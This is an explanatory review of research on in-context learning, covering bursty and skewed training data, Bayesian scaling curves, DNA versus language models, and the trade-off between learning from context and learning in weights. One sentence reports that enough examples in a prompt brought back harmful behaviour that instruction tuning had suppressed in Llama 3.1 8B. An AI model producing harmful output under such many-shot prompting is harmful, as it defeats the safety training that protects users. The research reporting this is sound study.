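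The review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and transformers learned to associate images with labels. Both relied mainly on the context when the data were diverse and shifted towards memory when the data were repetitive. People coped better than the transformers when the distribution changed, and they quickly returned to an earlier strategy when the old distribution came back. However, adults can already learn from context before the experiment begins, so the human result shows how diversity affects whether they use context or memory. The network results show how diversity affects whether the ability to learn from context develops at all.

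### Bursty and skewed data

Natural text is bursty, meaning that a name or an unusual word tends to occur several times close together and then not again for a long time. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* whether burstiness leads to in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character to classify. The roughly 1,600 characters had fixed labels. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. Another character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't just give the most common label. In the other sequences, all the characters were random.

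The test of in-context learning used two new characters, randomly labeled 0 and 1. Transformers trained on burstier sequences did better on this test but worse at recalling the labels of familiar characters. Increasing the number of characters or giving each character several possible labels had the same effect. So did making the drawings of each character more varied. This variation made the training task harder, but it evidently interfered with memorizing more than with using the context.

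When Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a simpler recurrent network of the same depth and size, in-context accuracy never rose above chance. At the time, this suggested that the effect of burstiness might be specific to transformers.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with thirteen architectures. Their recurrent networks also failed on average, but in the best runs all three types learned in context when at least 90% of the training sequences were bursty. Only LightConv, a convolutional network that weights earlier positions in the same way at every step, never did. The earlier failure therefore shows that recurrent networks are hard to train on this task, not that they can't learn it. Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky training settings.

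None of the thirteen architectures learned in context without bursty sequences, but the number they needed differed greatly, even between transformers. When half the sequences were bursty, a Llama 2-style transformer was strongly biased toward in-context learning, while a GPT-2-style one was not. RetNet, a recurrent architecture related to linear attention, had done very well on other in-context tasks but learned this one in only 2 of 108 runs.

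Natural data are also skewed, with a few very common items and many rare ones. A Zipf distribution describes this skew, with the probability of the item at rank *x* proportional to 1/xᵅ. With α = 1, Chan and colleagues' transformers learned new characters in context and also memorized the ten most common ones. With no skew they only learned in context, and with more skew they lost that ability. English also has an exponent of about 1, but this match alone doesn't establish a general law.

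A later experiment counts against this. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, trained transformers on 100 different rankings of the same items. The networks did well both from memory and from context when the exponent α was between 2 and 4. In that range, the most common ranking makes up between 61% and 92% of the data, whereas the most common of the 12,800 character classes at α = 1 makes up about 10%. In both tasks a moderate skew lets the two kinds of learning coexist, but at different exponents.

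### A regular curve in the number of examples

If in-context learners improve in a regular way as they receive more examples, we could predict their performance with many examples from their performance with a few. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for this from Bayes' rule. Let ρ be the prior probability of the right task, and let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities of a correct example under that task and under the alternative. After *n* examples, the probability of the next correct answer is

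p(n) = [ρP^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)Q^(Kn+1)] / [ρP^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)Q^(Kn)]

The number *K* allows examples to carry more or less evidence than a single Bayesian update. With ρ = 0.01, P = 0.9, Q = 0.1 and K = 1, the curve is S-shaped:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

If the prior were a hundred times smaller, the same rise would come only about two examples later. This fits what Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. According to their fitted curves, training the model to follow instructions lowered its prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought that behaviour out.

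Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian formula with three that had no Bayesian derivation, using small transformers trained on the synthetic text of Xie and colleagues. When they fitted each formula to the whole curve, all four had an average error of about 2.7 to 2.8% of the mean probability. When they fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the error was 4.9% for the Bayesian formula, 6.2% for a power law, and 8.1% and 11.4% for the other two. On seven Gemma and Llama models, all four were off by 16 to 17%. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

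All of those models were transformers trained on text or something like it. Breslow and colleagues compared language models with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. To give both the same tasks, they wrote 100 functions that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by flipping every bit or reversing the order. In each trial they chose random symbols for 0 and 1, using nucleotides for Evo2 and digits for the language model Qwen3. One example of flipping every bit might look like this:

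```
bits      01010000  10101111
DNA       TGTGTTTT  GTGTGGGG
digits    38383333  83838888
```

The real prompts had no space or arrow between input and output, and an unused symbol separated the examples. The query was never one of the examples, so the models could not look up the answer there. The largest models in the two families used similar amounts of computation in training.

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples in both families, so each doubling added about the same amount:

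accuracy ≈ a + b · log n

With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right, and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. A baseline that always guesses the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more examples. Smaller Qwen3 models sometimes got worse between 4 and 16 examples before improving again.

The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and there are only 256 possible inputs. The line could also come from averaging across tasks. Suppose a model masters each task suddenly, but needs 1 example for one task, 2 for another, 4 for another, and so on up to 128. Average accuracy across the eight tasks then rises by one eighth with every doubling, even though no single task follows a line. A smooth average is therefore compatible with the S-shaped curves of Arora and colleagues, and with many other curves.

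The models also had different strengths. Evo2 copied the input unchanged in five of eight trials (62.5%) and the largest Qwen3 model in one of eight (12.5%), while Qwen3 was better at reporting which bit was in the minority. However, eight trials per task is a small sample, and Qwen3 copies without difficulty when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Breslow and colleagues therefore take their results to show that Evo2 can learn in context, not that it does so better than Qwen3. Because Evo2 combines convolutions with attention, the comparison shows that in-context learning doesn't require human language, but not whether it requires attention.

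In other systems, more examples can make performance worse. In regression, the plain MLPs of Tong and Pehlevan got worse as the context grew, and with more than 26 examples they did no better than always answering zero, even though they had trained on contexts of that length. Mixers did not have this problem. Lee and colleagues trained their networks on up to 31 examples and tested them on as many as 1,023. Many got worse on the longer prompts, especially transformers and several architectures inspired by state-space models. A curve fitted to short prompts can't predict this decline unless we also know what lengths the system can handle.

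When Lee and colleagues trained their architectures on simple stories, most also showed an abrupt improvement in token-loss difference, like the one Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads. Most of these architectures have no attention heads, so some other mechanism must be able to produce this improvement.

### The trade-off with learning in weights

Transformers that rely more on the context often store less in their weights. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) attributes this to smaller prediction errors, since training has little to correct when the context already provides the right answer. Similarly, working memory helps people pick up a rule quickly, but they then retain it less well.

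The test of this explanation was adapted from a human experiment with lines that varied in length and angle. When one feature decides the category, people learn better if they see all the examples of one category before the other. When the category depends on both features, they learn better if the examples are mixed. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples in both cases, because training on one category made it forget the other.

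The researchers then trained a network on many related tasks until it could learn new ones in context, and it now showed both human patterns. When the task had a simple rule, the network learned it in context, made few errors and hardly changed its weights. On the harder categories, in-context learning failed, so the weights changed and the forgetting returned. The practice tasks had simple rules and unmixed examples, so the network's preference for unmixed examples came from its training and isn't independent evidence that it resembles people. The switch to the other human pattern when in-context learning fails is more informative, because it follows from how errors drive learning.

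A drug experiment gives similar evidence. In 2006, Frank and colleagues gave people midazolam, which temporarily impairs explicit memory, before they learned a set of ordered pairs. The drugged group later did better on new pairs than people who had not taken it, although each group had only 11 people. Russin and colleagues imitated this in transformers by disabling the attention heads that read the context while the networks learned a ranking. The networks then stored the ranking better in their weights but did worse on new rankings in context.

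### Design and realization properties

The results so far divide fairly well into Block's design and realization properties:

| Finding | Evidence across systems | Sort of property |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training favours using the context | Transformers, MLPs, Mixers; with enough data, chemical networks | Design |
| How much variety is needed | Differs between architectures | Realization |
| Recurring items in the context favour using it | All but one of thirteen architectures, in their best runs | Design |
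| The skew at which both kinds of learning coexist | Differs between two tasks for transformers | Depends on the set-up |
| More examples improve predictions | Common, but plain MLPs fail on long regression prompts | Design, within a system's limits |
| The longest prompt a system can use | Differs between architectures | Realization |
| Success in context reduces learning in weights | Transformers and people | Design, if errors drive learning |
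| Twelve numbers for matching two items | Simple reaction networks, but not winner-take-all ones | Realization |

The direction of an effect mostly carries over from one system to another, but thresholds and constants mostly don't. To call something a design property, we also need a reason to expect it. For task variety, the reason is that memorizing takes more storage or training time with each added task, while one general rule covers them all. This applies to any learner with limited resources, so we can make predictions about untested systems.

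### Whether the task explains everything

One could object that this agreement reveals nothing about in-context learners. If every good solution to a task has some property, every successful system will have it too, and studying the task alone would have been enough to find the property.

This is largely right about the failure to learn in context without bursty sequences. When Chan and colleagues drew characters at random from about 1,600, the character to be classified appeared among the eight before it only about 0.5% of the time, so no system could have gained much from using the context. Lampinen and colleagues come close to making informative contexts part of the definition of in-context learning, so finding that it needs them is hardly a discovery about learners.

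The effect of variety is different because it depends on the learners' limits. When a system trains on a fixed pool of regression tasks, the best possible predictor for those tasks is the one that memorizes them, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as the pool grows but never disappears. Systems switch to ridge regression because memorizing more tasks takes more resources.

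The character task separates the two explanations even more clearly. In a bursty sequence, a network can get the right label from either memory or context, so the task favours neither. Every network in Lee and colleagues' experiment reached nearly perfect accuracy in training, but some had memorized the labels and others had learned to use the context. The task alone can't explain why they differed, or why burstiness moved so many of them in the same direction.

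Russin and colleagues tested people and networks on a task with two routes to the answer that lead to different errors. The task is transitive inference, such as working out that Leo is taller than Zoe from "Leo is taller than Max" and "Max is taller than Zoe". A system can place everyone on a mental scale and compare positions, which is easier for people far apart in height. Or it can go through the statements one by one, which takes more steps for people far apart and gives more chances of a mistake. If positions on the scale have random errors with a standard deviation of one rank, and each step in the chain is right 95% of the time, the two routes give:

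| Distance in ranks | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing positions | 76% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Going step by step | 95% | 90% | 81% |

Forty people and small transformers were more accurate on items that were further apart in a ranking they had learned beforehand, but less accurate on items that were further apart in a new ranking given in the context. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same reversal. The task didn't require this, because a system could have built a scale from the statements in the context and compared positions on it. Russin and colleagues' explanation is that building a scale is worth the effort for a ranking that comes up repeatedly, but not for one needed only once.

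The small transformers had practised reasoning in steps, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so both may have acquired the human pattern from their training. Earlier studies also found the opposite effect of distance in language models given a ranking in context. The result counts against the idea that the task alone explains the pattern, but it doesn't show that the three systems developed it independently.

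The MLPs, the simulated chemicals and the language models in these comparisons also all learned by gradient descent, so whatever makes them stop memorizing could be specific to that method. People presumably learn differently, but they could already learn from context when the experiments on them began. A chemical network shaped by simulated evolution would be a better test. If it also memorized when there were few classes but learned to match when there were many, the effect of variety could not be due to gradient descent.
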